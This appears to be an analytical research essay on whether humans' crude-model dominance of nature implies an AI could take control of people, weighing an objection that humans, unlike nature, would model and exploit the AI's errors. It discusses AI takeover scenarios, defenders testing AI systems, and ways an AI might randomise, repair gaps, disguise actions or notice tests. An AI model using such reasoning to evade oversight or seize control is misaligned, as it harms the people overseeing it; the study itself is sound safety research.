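# Nature did not fight back: does human dominance of the biosphere show what an AI could do against people who model it?

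## The argument from human dominance and the objection to it

The argument from human dominance concerns how much an artificial intelligence (AI) would need to understand to take control away from people. Humans came to control much of the Earth while understanding very little about how it works, and some people infer that an AI with an equally poor understanding of humans could come to control humans. If a patchy understanding was enough for humans, the strange mistakes that AI systems make do not by themselves show that an AI could never take control.

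In steps, the argument runs:

1. Humans took control of most of the biosphere, meaning the Earth's living things and the places where they live.
2. For nearly all of that time their understanding of the biosphere was crude. It was full of errors and blanks, though good enough to guide some successful action.
3. So a crude understanding can be enough to take control of something far more complicated than anyone's picture of it.
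4. Human society is like the biosphere in whatever respects made a crude understanding enough.
5. Therefore an AI with a crude understanding of humans could take control of them.

The passivity objection denies premise 4, the likeness between human society and the biosphere. The conclusion is also only about what an AI could do. Whether an AI would try is a separate question, which Carlsmith (2021) addresses in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* by examining the incentives a planning system might have to gain power as a means to its other goals.

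Few people dispute premise 1. Humans and their livestock now outweigh all the wild mammals on Earth many times over. Vinding (2020) points out in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* that people harvest and use hundreds of quintillions of joules of energy a year, while other animals have only what they digest. Carlsmith's examples are Tokyo, the Large Hadron Collider and the Bingham Canyon Mine, though he adds that human control over other species still has limits.

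### World models and their gaps

A world model is what an agent uses to predict the results of its actions. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* gives the example that people know, without trying it, not to step in front of a moving train. The idea goes back at least to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943 that an organism with a small-scale model of reality in its head could try out alternatives there before acting.

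A crude world model is incomplete or wrong in many places but still good enough to guide some successful action. Someone new to a town may know one route to work and one to the supermarket, and arrive on time even if she is quite wrong about which way the river runs between them. A gap in her model is a situation in which it gives a wrong prediction or none at all, such as when the council closes the bridge on her route.

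Something similar happened to a language model that researchers from Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology trained to give directions in Manhattan. According to Quanta Magazine, its directions between any two points were nearly perfect, but its performance collapsed when the researchers blocked a random 1% of the streets. The model had learned a patchwork of corner-by-corner guesses rather than a consistent map. Quanta Magazine reserves the term "world model" for something more coherent. For the inference from human dominance, the right sense is a looser one that includes such patchworks, because people also relied on a patchwork of rules of thumb for most of history.

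### How little people knew

Farming is roughly 12,000 years old. For almost all of that time, farmers saved seed from their best plants and bred from their best animals without any theory of heredity. Gregor Mendel published his experiments on peas in 1866, and biologists mostly ignored them until 1900. Germ theory gained general acceptance only in the later nineteenth century. The word "ecology" also dates from 1866, when people had already been burning and felling forests for thousands of years.

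People were sometimes wrong about why their models of nature worked. Europeans long blamed marsh fevers on bad air and drained marshes to get rid of it. Draining helped because it removed the breeding places of the mosquitoes that carry malaria, but nobody knew that mosquitoes carried it until the end of the nineteenth century. People also crowded into cities without knowing that dirty water carried cholera. They died in great numbers, but the cities kept growing.

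In a comment under the forum post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a reader jokes that humans took more than 100,000 years to figure out how plants work, and that anyone who built an AI that slow would be laughed at for calling it human-level. The figure is about the right order of magnitude.

However, human power grew fastest in the last few centuries, when human knowledge also improved fastest. Vinding describes each as advancing the other, with better knowledge producing better technology and better instruments producing more knowledge. Knowledge still had large gaps in the scientific period (manufacturers sold the refrigerant gases that damage the ozone layer for decades before chemists predicted the damage). But while crude models were enough for a good deal of control, people gained more as their models improved. The record therefore supports premise 2 more firmly for hunting,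 farming and the clearing of land than for the scale of control that people have now.

### The gorilla problem

The best-known related argument is the gorilla problem, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell named in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. In a passage that Butterick quotes in *Domination*, Russell writes that about ten million years ago the ancestors of the modern gorilla accidentally gave rise to the lineage that led to humans. Gorillas now have only the future that humans allow them. The problem is whether humans could keep their own supremacy and autonomy alongside machines much more intelligent than they are.

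Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, argues that intelligence gives humans power over other species and that humans will build systems with superhuman intelligence, so humans face the problem of keeping power, forever, over things more powerful than themselves. Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, calls a similar argument the "second species" argument, according to which humanity might become only the second most powerful species on Earth.

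All of these rest on superior intelligence. The inference from human dominance rests instead on the claim that crude models are sufficient, and it is open to different criticisms.

The usual criticism of the gorilla problem is that more intelligent animals do not reliably control less intelligent ones. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, observes that elephants have not won over gnats in any sense. Carlsmith writes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* adds that lions and leopards fairly often kill chimpanzees. These examples would be unexpected if smarter species generally ruled, so human dominance starts to look like a single exception that needs its own explanation.

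Grace argues that humans are powerful because they share what they learn and accumulate it over generations. She imagines Alice, a Stone Age genius who may struggle all day to get a pot of water, and Bob, an average person in present-day America who can have drinks brought to him from across the oceans. Bob's power comes from intelligence, but mostly other people's. This is a serious problem for the view that a machine slightly cleverer than one person would overpower everybody. It weakens the inference from human dominance much less, because a stock of shared know-how is still a world model, held by a society rather than one person, and for most of history it was a crude one. Grace guesses that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing such a stock.

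Butterick goes furthest in separating control from intelligence. He expects an AI that dominates humans to be "brutally stupid" and to work by manipulating people, who are plentiful and easy to steer by algorithm. He says he offers this without authority, and he gives little evidence for it. But his view shows that one can worry about AI dominating humans without assuming it would be more intelligent than they are.

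But an argument that drops the assumption of superior intelligence has a weakness. The machine in the gorilla problem would presumably understand people better than they understand it. An AI with a crude world model might not, and the people defending against it would be the ones it misunderstands. The main question is then what those people could do with its mistakes, and the answer depends a great deal on the AI's surroundings.

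### A rock slope, a rat population and a rival general

Suppose a commander has to take an army over a mountain pass, on a road below a slope of loose rock. His engineers do not understand well what holds the slope up, and if they cut into it in the wrong place, it may come down on them. But the rocks will not fall any sooner because the army plans to camp underneath. The slope is a passive environment, meaning that its behaviour does not depend on what the commander plans or is likely to do.

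Rats live in the army's grain stores. When the soldiers put out poison, rats that survive eating it learn to avoid the bait, and over generations more of the rats can tolerate the poison because those that can't are killed. The rats are a reactive environment, which changes through learning or evolution in response to what the agent has already done. They don't foresee the agent's plans, so they will still be unprepared for a poison they have never encountered.

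A rival general is on the far side of the pass. He predicts which road the army will take and posts his men there before it sets out. If he discovers that the commander always believes villagers, he will pay them to lie. He is an opponent who models back, meaning that he predicts the commander's plans and chooses his own actions accordingly.

If the commander's map is wrong about one river crossing in a hundred and he faces only difficult terrain, he will run into the error by chance, about once in a hundred crossings. Rats would exploit such an error to some extent, because the survivors collect wherever the soldiers forget to look, but this takes time and many rats die. The general, once he has worked out which crossing is wrong on the map, will try to make the commander use it every time it matters. The map is no worse than before, but how often its error comes up now depends on the general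 rather than on chance alone. Similarly, the researchers testing the Manhattan directions blocked streets at random, but someone who wanted the system to fail would have chosen which streets to block.

Carlsmith draws much the same distinction, but about the opponent humans would face. He writes that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but is not trying to avoid being cleaned up, whereas a power-seeking AI would be working against the people who wanted to stop it. The passivity objection is that the AI would face an active opponent too.

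### The objection and two replies

According to the passivity objection, human dominance of the biosphere does not show what an AI could do against people, because the biosphere was not an opponent that modeled humans back. People defending themselves, on this view, would study the AI, find the gaps in its world model and steer it into them.

Parts of this idea are easy to find in the literature. In a short talk for Big Think, a speaker says that gorillas could save their species only by ganging up against humans, which they cannot do. In a 2015 talk quoted in AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked why the chimpanzees never flicked humanity's off switch. He answered that humans are "an intelligent adversary" who can anticipate threats and plan around them, and added that a superintelligent machine could do the same, much better.

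Vinding comes closer to arguing this. He argues that the difference in understanding between chimpanzees and modern humans was a step from zero to one, which cannot be repeated. Chimpanzees have no abstract concepts for understanding human politics or science. Humans already have physics, economics, game theory and several sciences of the mind, and can apply them to minds more capable than their own. He quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who similarly says that goldfish fail to understand humans mainly because they seem incapable of any abstract comprehension, a limitation humans do not share.

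This supports the part of the objection that says humans could model an AI, but Vinding's essay does not address what defenders would gain from doing so. Understanding a mind in general does not tell them where it will make its next mistake, as one of his own figures illustrates. He estimates that the best possible chess program would be rated about 700 points above the best human player, and takes this as a sign that top humans are already fairly close to the best possible play. But with a gap of 700 points, the human would score only about 1.5 percent. A grandmaster can know exactly how a chess program works and still lose to it nearly every time. Defenders of a society would have options that a chess player lacks, since chess has fixed rules and gives both sides equal forces.

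Carlsmith makes a related but separate point. He writes that chimpanzees did nothing to steer the process that produced humans, while humans will control many aspects of how they build and empower AI. Humans have that advantage as builders, before any contest begins. The passivity objection is about what people could do during the contest, against a system that had already turned out badly, so someone could accept either point and reject the other.

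Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) give a reason to take the objection seriously, though they do not settle it. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, they list strategic competence separately from capability as a condition for an AI catastrophe, and they warn that evidence for one step towards a catastrophe does not automatically support the rest. Success against soils and forests is evidence about one sort of task. Showing that it carries over to rivals who make their own plans requires a separate argument.

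There are two main replies. One is that humans have also beaten other humans, who did model them back. The Spanish conquistadors, for example, did so in the Americas with very crude ideas of the societies they were attacking. The other is that a large enough advantage in strength or speed makes resistance ineffective, so people might find every gap in an AI's world model and still be unable to use any of them in time.

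## The case that passivity makes the difference

Skill at dealing with things that do not plan is poor evidence of skill at dealing with people who do. This idea is much older than the debate about AI, and both replies have to overcome it. A mathematician, a general and a pair of economists each arrived at a version of it, and part of it has since been proved.

### Wiener's two devils

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), described two devils that a scientist might be playing against. *Norbert Wiener's Animal/Machine* quotes the passage from his 1950 book. The Augustinian devil stands for the disorder in nature and is named after St Augustine, who saw evil as a lack of something rather than a power of its own. Wiener writes that this devil "plays a difficult game" but that human intelligence can defeat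 him. The Manichaean devil, named after a religion that saw evil as an independent power at war with good, plays poker and bluffs.

Once a scientist has worked out how the Augustinian devil operates, her knowledge stays useful because he does not change his methods to confuse her. The Manichaean devil keeps his methods secret and changes them as soon as someone starts to see through them, so using what she learns about him may make it out of date.

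Wiener thought mistakes also matter differently against the two devils. A physicist can botch an experiment and repeat it the next day, and nature will not have prepared for the second attempt. Her success therefore depends on her best moments, while a chess player's depends on his worst, because an alert opponent can exploit a single slip. Wiener admitted that carelessness at critical moments kept spoiling his chess, though he did effective work in science.

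On this view, humans have dealt with the biosphere as physicists deal with their subject matter, which does not plan against them. People who drained marshes to get rid of bad air could be wrong about the air for centuries because nothing in the marsh was waiting to exploit the mistake when it would do the most harm. Wiener allowed a partial exception for living things, since a germ may mutate just when medicine seems to have beaten it, which can look deliberate even though it isn't.

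Wiener also thought that scientists do well to assume that nature is not trying to trick them, because guarding against tricks would waste their effort. In war and politics, though, he thought the same assumption makes them easy to fool. An AI that had learned mainly from problems that involve no opponent might bring a similar habit to a contest with people. But Wiener was generalising from experience, and his remarks cannot show whether any particular machine would have this weakness.

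The Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz had made a similar distinction more than a century before in *On War*, where he sorts activities by what they act upon. The mechanical arts act on inanimate matter. The fine arts act on human minds and feelings, which are alive but, in his view, passive and yielding. War acts on "a living and reacting force", and he blames constant errors in military theory on people who looked for laws like those of dead matter. Persuasion by an AI would act on human minds, as the fine arts do, but an audience that knows someone is trying to manipulate it, and has reason to resist, is more like an enemy army than a concert audience.

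### Anticipation without hostility

Wiener and Clausewitz both had enemies in mind, but a plan can go wrong merely because people foresee it, even when nobody wants it to fail. The economists Kydland and Prescott showed this in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), which criticised the use of optimal control theory in economic planning. Optimal control theory is a set of methods for steering a system by choosing the best action at each moment given its current state. The methods work when the state depends only on past and present actions, but the state of an economy also depends on what people expect the government to do next.

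In one of their examples, the government would prefer that nobody build houses on a flood plain. But once the houses exist, its best course is to protect them with dams and levees. People can predict this, so they build the houses and the government builds the dams. They would have stayed away if they had expected no dams. The government may know everything about rivers and construction costs and still end up with the result it wanted to avoid, because people can predict what it will do.

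Their main example concerns inflation. In the model they use, unemployment depends on whether inflation surprises people:

unemployment = λ × (expected inflation − actual inflation) + natural rate

Here λ is a positive constant, and the natural rate is the level of unemployment when there is no surprise. Suppose that λ is 0.5, the natural rate is 5%, and people expect inflation of 2%. A government that produces inflation of 6% can then bring unemployment down to 3%. But if people foresee the 6%, unemployment stays at 5% and the country only gets higher inflation. The government relied on a real relationship, but that relationship disappears when people know the government is relying on it.

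Kydland and Prescott point out that a change of government can alter what people do immediately, before the new government has adopted any policy, because people already have some idea of what it will want. The rats in the grain stores could not anticipate in this way. People don't need to forecast policy perfectly, as long as they know something about how the government's decisions will change with conditions. This helps the passivity objection, since nobody expects defenders to understand an AI completely.

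Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, stresses that the result holds even when all households are identical and there is no conflict between them and the government. People actively trying to defeat a planner would presumably cause it more trouble than households only looking after themselves.

But Kydland and Prescott's planner can often still manage the economy when it has to keep re-estimating its model as people adapt to its policies. In most of their examples, this process settles on a policy that is workable but worse than the best available. In some plausible cases it never settles, and attempts to stabilise the economy make it less stable. Their remedy is for the government to bind itself to a rule. That makes it more predictable, which helps because the public is not its enemy. An AI trying to take control from people would be less likely to gain from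 announcing its plans, unless it was making threats.

### Plans that run through other people

In *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (The New Atlantis, 2023), Adam Elkus applies this sort of reasoning to stories of AI takeover. In the stories he criticises, a machine with no body persuades, bribes and blackmails its way to power. Only the humans encounter what Clausewitz called friction, the faults, accidents and resistance that make a plan harder to carry out than to draw up.

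Elkus's main example is Vladimir Putin's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Putin planned it largely alone and in secret, and depended on informants and intelligence officers to tell him how Ukrainians would respond. According to Elkus, people at each level told their superiors what they wanted to hear. Putin ended up with a false picture of Ukraine, and nobody around him had the power to contradict it.

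The people who misled Putin were on his own side. They weren't trying to defeat him, but they were modelling him, because they predicted how he would take bad news and adjusted their reports to suit. An AI that had to act through human accomplices would have the same problem with them, even before anyone organised a defence. The problem would be smaller if the AI could use tools and equipment directly, and Elkus argues mostly against scenarios in which it can't.

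Some of Elkus's other evidence gives the objection weaker support. Machines break down, but humans met plenty of that kind of friction while taking over the biosphere. American health authorities' failure to get people to wear masks during the Covid-19 pandemic shows that large populations are hard to steer, but not that they would find and exploit a planner's errors. The Uber and Lyft drivers who colluded to set off price surges are a better example, because they gamed the software that managed them. Elkus concedes that none of this decisively refutes the takeover scenarios, but he complains that they let human selfishness and unreason work only in the machine's favour.

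Sienicki and Sienicki define the missing skill more carefully. They call it strategic competence, the ability to anticipate how other agents will respond, allocate resources, revise plans and adapt when the first actions fail. They distinguish it from technical skill but allow that the two may overlap. Anyone who describes an AI that keeps adapting to human opposition therefore has to explain why it would have this competence, and excellent results in mathematics or engineering would not be a sufficient explanation.

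Their paper is conceptual and has no data on how closely the two skills are correlated in practice. They add that an AI could do great harm without any strategic competence, because an error can have large consequences without any planning against anyone. The passivity objection therefore gives no reason to worry less about accidents.

### What a 2% error rate is worth to an opponent

Suppose that an AI's world model is wrong in 2% of the situations it might meet, and that its plan passes through ten situations and fails if the model is wrong in any of them. In a passive environment, where no opponent steers the AI toward its model's errors, it meets them only by chance. The plan then succeeds with probability 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, so even a crude model does fairly well.

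Suppose defenders can test the AI beforehand on 50 situations drawn at random from the same pool. The chance that all the tests miss is 0.98⁵⁰, about 36%, so the defenders find at least one gap about 64% of the time. Suppose also that when they find one, they steer the plan into it half the time. The plan fails for that reason in about 32% of cases. In the other 68%, it still has an 82% chance of getting through its ten situations by luck. Overall, it succeeds about 56% of the time.

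The table gives the same calculation for a much better model, one that is wrong in only 0.1% of situations.

| What the plan faces | Success if 2% of situations are gaps | Success if 0.1% are gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Errors met by chance | 82% | 99% |
| 50 tests, then steering that works half the time | 56% | 97% |
| 50 tests, then steering that always works | 30% | 94% |
| A gap the defenders already know, and steering that always works | 0% | 0% |

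A better model protects the AI mainly by making its gaps harder to find. Defenders need about 150 tests for a 95% chance of finding a gap if the model gets 2% of situations wrong, and about 3,000 if it gets 0.1% wrong. But having rarer gaps doesn't protect the AI from defenders who already know one and can always steer the plan into it.

Several of the assumptions favour the defenders. The tests have to resemble the situations in the real contest, the defenders have to recognise a gap when they see one, and the AI must not notice the tests and change its behaviour. The most doubtful assumption is probably that defenders who know the AI misjudges a certain situation can also bring that situation about at the right moment.

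The calculation also treats errors as independent, but real errors often cluster. If the model were either right in all ten situations or wrong in all ten, the plan would have a 98% chance of success. If all 50 tests came from one such cluster, they would provide no more information than a single test.

The AI might also learn from its losses. Suppose there are 1,000 possible situations, so a 2% error rate means 20 gaps. Suppose also that the AI permanently repairs each gap after it causes one loss. Even if the defenders know all 20 gaps and can always steer the AI into them, it loses only its first 20 plans and wins every one after that. Over 100 plans it succeeds 80% of the time, about as often as an AI that runs into its gaps by chance and never repairs them. Over 1,000 plans it succeeds 98% of the time.

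If the same AI met its gaps only by chance, and repaired them as it went, it would lose about 12 of its first 100 plans. Most of the remaining gaps would cause losses later. So once the AI can repair gaps, the defenders hardly increase its total losses, but they make the losses come earlier and choose which plans to spoil.

That choice could matter more than the total. If the AI's first plan is an attempt to take control, and people shut the system down when it fails, the AI never repairs anything. The AI also has to work out why it lost before it can repair anything, and defenders may be able to hide the reason. And the calculation assumes a fixed set of situations, but people can invent new ones.

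### Guessing against someone who can predict the guess

Computer scientists study a simpler version of this contest, which they call online learning. In each round, a learner makes a prediction or chooses an action, then finds out how well it did. Researchers usually measure its performance by its regret, which is how much worse it does over all the rounds than the best fixed choice in hindsight would have done. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

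Suppose the learner must predict whether the next digit will be 0 or 1, and that it is deterministic, so its past observations fully determine its prediction. An opponent who knows the learner's rule can calculate each prediction and choose the other digit, making the learner wrong in every round. The *Lecture Notes* (2019) on optimization for machine learning point out that a much simpler adviser would do better. If one adviser always says 0 and another always says 1, exactly one of them is wrong in each round, so the better one is wrong at most half the time. After 10,000 rounds, the learner has made 10,000 errors, and its regret relative to the better adviser is at least 5,000.

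The learner's sophistication doesn't matter. If a huge neural network always gives the same output for the same input, an opponent that can run a copy of it can beat it at this game as easily as it can beat a rule that always outputs 0.

The learner can escape by leaving its final choice to chance. A standard method gives each option a weight, reduces that weight whenever the option is wrong, and chooses at random in proportion to the weights. If the weights start equal and each error reduces a weight by 10%, then after one round in which 1 was correct, the chance of predicting 1 rises from 50% to about 53%.

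Randomising works even if the opponent knows the method and can calculate the probabilities exactly. *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension* (2023) analyses a game in which the opponent sees the learner's probability, but not the random draw, before choosing the digit. Only learners that randomise can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds. For a choice between two options, *Efficient and Optimal Fixed-Time Regret with Two Experts* (2022) gives a method whose regret over T rounds is at most √(T/2π) plus a constant. Over 10,000 rounds this is about 40 plus the constant, compared with at least 5,000 for the deterministic learner.

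A player facing nature does not need to randomise. Belmega, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2018), in *Online convex optimization and no-regret learning*, use the example of a gambler choosing among slot machines. If each machine pays out according to fixed odds, a deterministic policy can learn which is best and achieve vanishing average regret. If an informed adversary sets the payouts, deterministic policies fail, and the gambler has to randomise. Kydland and Prescott also say in a footnote that games against nature require only deterministic strategies.

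These results directly support the objection. A method can work very well in a passive environment and still lose every round to an opponent who predicts it, and thousands of years of success against soils and forests would not reveal that weakness.

But an AI could adopt the simple remedy of randomising its predictions, and many AI systems already choose their outputs partly at random. A stronger form of the objection is that randomising would gain them little. An opponent who sees the probabilities will choose whichever digit the learner is less likely to predict, so the learner will be wrong at least half the time. Its regret can stay low because the best fixed choice does hardly any better. Randomising keeps the learner from being wrong every time, but it still predicts no better than a coin toss. A plan that needed ten correct predictions in a row would succeed about once in a thousand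 attempts.

### When the opponent reacts

Regret also leaves out how a player's actions change her opponent's later behavior. Suppose that a diplomat insults a foreign court in her first week, and the court is hostile to her for the rest of the year. Her regret for each later week is how much better a polite remark would have done that week, given that the court was already hostile. If the court would have ignored the remark, her regret for those weeks is zero, even though a polite first week would have given her a much better year.

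Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, identify this problem and propose another measure, which they call policy regret. Let fₜ be the learner's loss in round t, which may depend on everything the learner has done up to then. Leaving aside the averaging over random choices, the two measures are:

regret = Σ fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) − min over y of Σ fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, y)

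policy regret = Σ fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) − min over y of Σ fₜ(y, …, y)

The x's are the learner's actual choices and y is a fixed alternative. In the first formula, the opponent still reacts to the x's, as if the learner had played y in secret. In the second, the learner plays y from the start and the opponent reacts to y. The two measures are equal if the opponent ignores the learner's past actions. Otherwise they can differ greatly, and *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) agrees that ordinary regret then has no natural interpretation.

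A learner can even achieve low regret by making things worse for itself. Arora and colleagues imagine an action to which the opponent always responds by giving every option the maximum loss in the next round. A learner that repeats this action suffers the maximum loss each time, but its regret hardly grows because every alternative looks equally bad.

Their main negative result is that no learner can guarantee policy regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds. However the learner randomises, it chooses some option first with positive probability. The opponent can single out that option. If the learner starts with it, the learner suffers the maximum loss in every later round, whatever it does. If the learner starts with anything else, it never loses. With only two options, the learner must start with one of them with a probability of at least a half. Over 10,000 rounds, its expected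 loss is then about 5,000 or more, even though its ordinary regret is zero and starting with the other option would have led to no loss.

Another of their examples comes closer to the opponent that the passivity objection describes. EXP3 is a widely used learning algorithm that assigns each option a probability and chooses at random accordingly. Suppose the opponent repeats EXP3's calculations and sets the loss on each option equal to the probability that EXP3 will choose it. Whenever EXP3 becomes more likely to choose an option, the loss on that option rises. Its probabilities therefore drift towards equality, and it keeps losing at a steady rate. A player who stuck to any single option would do far better against the same opponent, because the opponent's calculations would give that option a lower and lower probability, and the loss on it would shrink. EXP3's randomness does not protect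 it, because the opponent only needs to know how the algorithm learns and doesn't have to predict its individual choices.

How much this shows about a contest between people and an AI depends on what the defenders can do. The opponent in the proof can impose the maximum loss forever after a single wrong choice. A government that could permanently shut down an AI after its first hostile act would have something like that power. The proof also shows only that some such opponent exists for each learner, so real defenders would have to work out which first move to punish.

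Arora and colleagues also show that learners do much better against opponents whose reactions depend only on the learner's last few actions. The learner can repeat an action for a block of rounds longer than the opponent's memory and treat the block as a single round. At the start of each block the opponent is still reacting to the previous block's action, but after that the learner sees how it responds to the new one. For a choice among a fixed number of options, policy regret then grows roughly as T²ᐟ³. With 10,000 rounds, the learner would use blocks of about 20 rounds, and its policy regret would be a few hundred times a factor that increases with the length of the opponent's memory.

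Human societies have written records and institutions that can preserve grievances for generations, so an AI could not safely assume that they would forget an early hostile act after 20 rounds of good behaviour. But people do forget, governments change, and a system that could copy itself or disguise its actions might avoid having its earlier behaviour counted against it. The mathematics shows how much a long memory helps an opponent, but not how long human memory would be in practice.

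### Playing safe in the wrong game

Some strategies work even when the opponent knows them. In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in any such game with two players and a finite number of moves, each side has a minimax strategy, which guarantees the best result it can secure against the strongest possible play. The strategy usually involves some randomness. An opponent who knows it completely still cannot push the player below the guaranteed result. In rock-paper-scissors, someone who picks each move at random with equal probability will break even on average, even if he tells everyone he is doing so.

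Suppose the commander in the mountains has to send supplies by one of two roads. The high road can carry 100 wagonloads and the low road only 50. The rival general has enough men to guard one road, and nothing gets through on a guarded road. If the commander always uses the better road, the general guards it and the army starves. The minimax strategy is to choose at random each day, with a one-in-three chance of using the high road and a two-in-three chance of using the low road. Whichever road the general guards, about 33 loads arrive on average. Knowing these odds does not help him unless he also learns each day's choice before he posts his men.

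This is a good reply to the simplest version of the objection, which assumes that anyone who can predict an AI can exploit it. If an AI played a minimax strategy, its opponents could study it as much as they liked and still be unable to exploit it. But the AI can only work out such a strategy if it knows what game it is playing.

Suppose the commander's map is wrong and the low road can carry only 10 loads. He still uses the high road a third of the time. The general, who has seen the low road, guards the high one every day, and an average of about 7 loads get through. A commander with the right figures would have sent nearly all his wagons by the low road and received about 9, so the error loses him only about 2 loads.

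Now suppose the two roads meet at a ford that is missing from the commander's map. The general puts all his men at the ford, and no supplies arrive, however carefully the commander randomises between the roads. The commander calculated his guarantee using only the moves he had thought of, which did not include blocking the ford.

A crude world model is likely to misjudge some of what people value and omit some of what they can do. If an AI is slightly wrong about how much people value something, its minimax strategy may lose only a little. If it has overlooked something people can do, the strategy may be worthless, and an opponent who studies it has a strong reason to look for such omissions. Belmega and colleagues note that game theory makes strong assumptions about how rational the players are and what information they have. Online learning avoids most of these assumptions by allowing losses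 from any source, including moves the learner has never imagined.

But online learning gets its guarantees by taking losses and adjusting over many rounds, so the learner has to survive those losses. Minimax play can protect an agent in the first round, but only if the agent has the right model of the game. An AI with a crude model, making a single unrepeatable attempt to take control, would have neither protection. If people let it practise on them first, in small contests that it could survive losing, they would be helping it build the model that minimax play requires.

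## The reply that humans have also beaten strategic rivals

People have taken control of other people as well as of soils and forests, and their human opponents could study them and plan against them. If some of the winners understood their opponents poorly, then an agent with a crude world model can sometimes beat opponents who model it, and the passivity objection is much weaker.

Daniel Kokotajlo's *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020) looks at three European commanders of the early sixteenth century: Hernán Cortés in Mexico, Francisco Pizarro in Peru and Afonso de Albuquerque in the Indian Ocean. Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer large parts of the world quickly, even with a tiny fraction of the world's resources, technology and cunning only somewhat better than its opponents', very little knowledge of the place it is entering, and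 quarrels in its own ranks. He infers that an AI might take over in similar circumstances.

In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk he gave a few months later, Kokotajlo describes his target as the view that an AI starting out in a laboratory would need some god-like advantage to become stronger than the rest of the world combined. He thinks of takeover as a process of getting people to obey. Each victory brings new allies for the next battle, and people join the claimant they expect others to join. He was not answering the passivity objection, but his claim that the conquerors began with very little knowledge bears directly on it. He admitted that he was no historian and had not studied the cases in detail, and he said that one set of historical cases could not prove anything about AI.

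### Cortés in Mexico

Cortés landed in Yucatán in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, including more than 200,000 in its island capital, Tenochtitlan. According to Kokotajlo, Cortés had heard rumours of a rich empire but knew little about the weapons and tactics he would face. The Spanish had known about the Americas for less than thirty years.

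Cortés learned the most useful things from his interpreters, above all Malinche, an indigenous woman who spoke Nahuatl, the language of the Aztecs. The historian Camilla Townsend (2003) writes in *Burying the White Gods* that he soon knew the Aztecs had the strongest army in the land and made other cities choose between tribute and brutal defeat, and that his best strategy was to turn those cities against them. He could hardly have learned this by watching from the coast.

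The people of Tlaxcala, old enemies of the Aztecs, fought Cortés briefly and then became his most important allies. They had good strategic reasons, but Townsend thinks Cortés's own account shows that the deciding reason they submitted was to keep him from burning more of their villages. He had already burned more than ten, one of which had over 3,000 houses.

By the final assault on Tenochtitlan in May 1521, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and, on Kokotajlo's figures, between 80,000 and 200,000 allied warriors. The defenders numbered between 80,000 and 300,000. The two armies may therefore have been about the same size, and Cortés's had at least 80 allies for every Spaniard.

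According to *Conquistadors and Aztecs*, the familiar question of how a few hundred men could capture the city rests on highly suspect assumptions. The historian Matthew Restall (2016) traces the heroic version of events to Cortés's secretary and chaplain, Francisco López de Gómara, who based it largely on Cortés's own letters to the king. A reader of Kokotajlo's talk, citing an earlier book by Restall, added that the peoples of Mexico were already looking for allies against one another, especially against the strongest local power. On this view, the Tlaxcalans and the Spaniards were using each other equally.

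This does not refute Kokotajlo's argument, because he gives diplomacy much of the credit himself. But how well each ally understood the Aztecs matters for the passivity objection. The Spaniards had a crude model of them, while the Tlaxcalans had fought them for generations.

Townsend finds no meaningful evidence that anyone before the conquest told of the god Quetzalcoatl promising to return from the east. The parts of the story that the Aztecs mistook Cortés for him came together in a single account only in the 1560s. If the story were true, the Aztecs would barely have counted as opponents who modelled the Spanish in return.

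The emperor Moctezuma, by contrast, had the sea watched after the first sighting of a Spanish ship in 1517. When Cortés landed, Moctezuma sent painters to record the numbers of men, horses and boats, and his messengers followed the Spaniards through every town on their route. By the time the Spaniards reached the capital, he had heard so many reports of their standard sermon that he asked them not to give it again. He probably knew more about Cortés's small force than Cortés knew about his empire.

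Moctezuma had also worked out that the Spaniards won battles in the open field. Townsend argues that this is why he let them into the city. Even if he could have overwhelmed them, heavy losses in a battle outside his own capital would have shown his subject cities that he was weak. Cortés did not understand local politics well enough at the time to see this. This gap in his model came at a crucial point, but it did him no harm because Moctezuma had no good way to exploit it.

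Moctezuma could count the expedition's 500 men very accurately, but he had little idea what lay behind them or how many more might come. He consulted priests and sages from across his kingdom, and they could find nothing about who the strangers were. One man did warn him that the first explorers had come only to scout a route and that others would follow. But Moctezuma could not send anyone to look at Spain, whereas by July 1520 people in Brussels could visit an exhibition of Aztec treasures.

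Kokotajlo writes that Cortés took the emperor hostage in his own palace and ruled the city through him. Cortés claimed to have done this within about a week of arriving. Townsend, following the historian Francis Brooks, doubts this and dates the arrest to April 1520, when the Spaniards had been in the city for about five months. A larger Spanish force under Pánfilo de Narváez had just landed to arrest Cortés, so he had little left to lose. Until then, the Spaniards were probably guests who depended on the city for food. If she is right, Cortés seized the emperor only after months of collecting information, and his first crude model would not have been enough for him to rule the city.

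Then, while Cortés was away dealing with Narváez, the men he had left behind made the mistake of attacking dancers at a religious festival, and the city rose against them. Between 400 and 600 Spaniards and at least 1,000 Tlaxcalans died as they fled along the causeways.

An AI whose first attempt went this badly might not get another. Cortés had seriously misjudged the people of Tenochtitlan, but he was able to try again because the Tlaxcalans took him in and ten ships arrived with men and supplies over the following months.

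### Pizarro and the revolt of Manco Inca

Pizarro arrived in Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers. The empire was much bigger than the Aztecs' and was in the middle of a plague and a civil war, in which the emperor Atahualpa had just defeated his brother. Pizarro promised that he came in peace with gifts and useful information, so Atahualpa let him approach. Pizarro then ambushed him, killed his retinue and took him hostage. The emperor's other forces held back, probably because the guns frightened them and they feared for his life.

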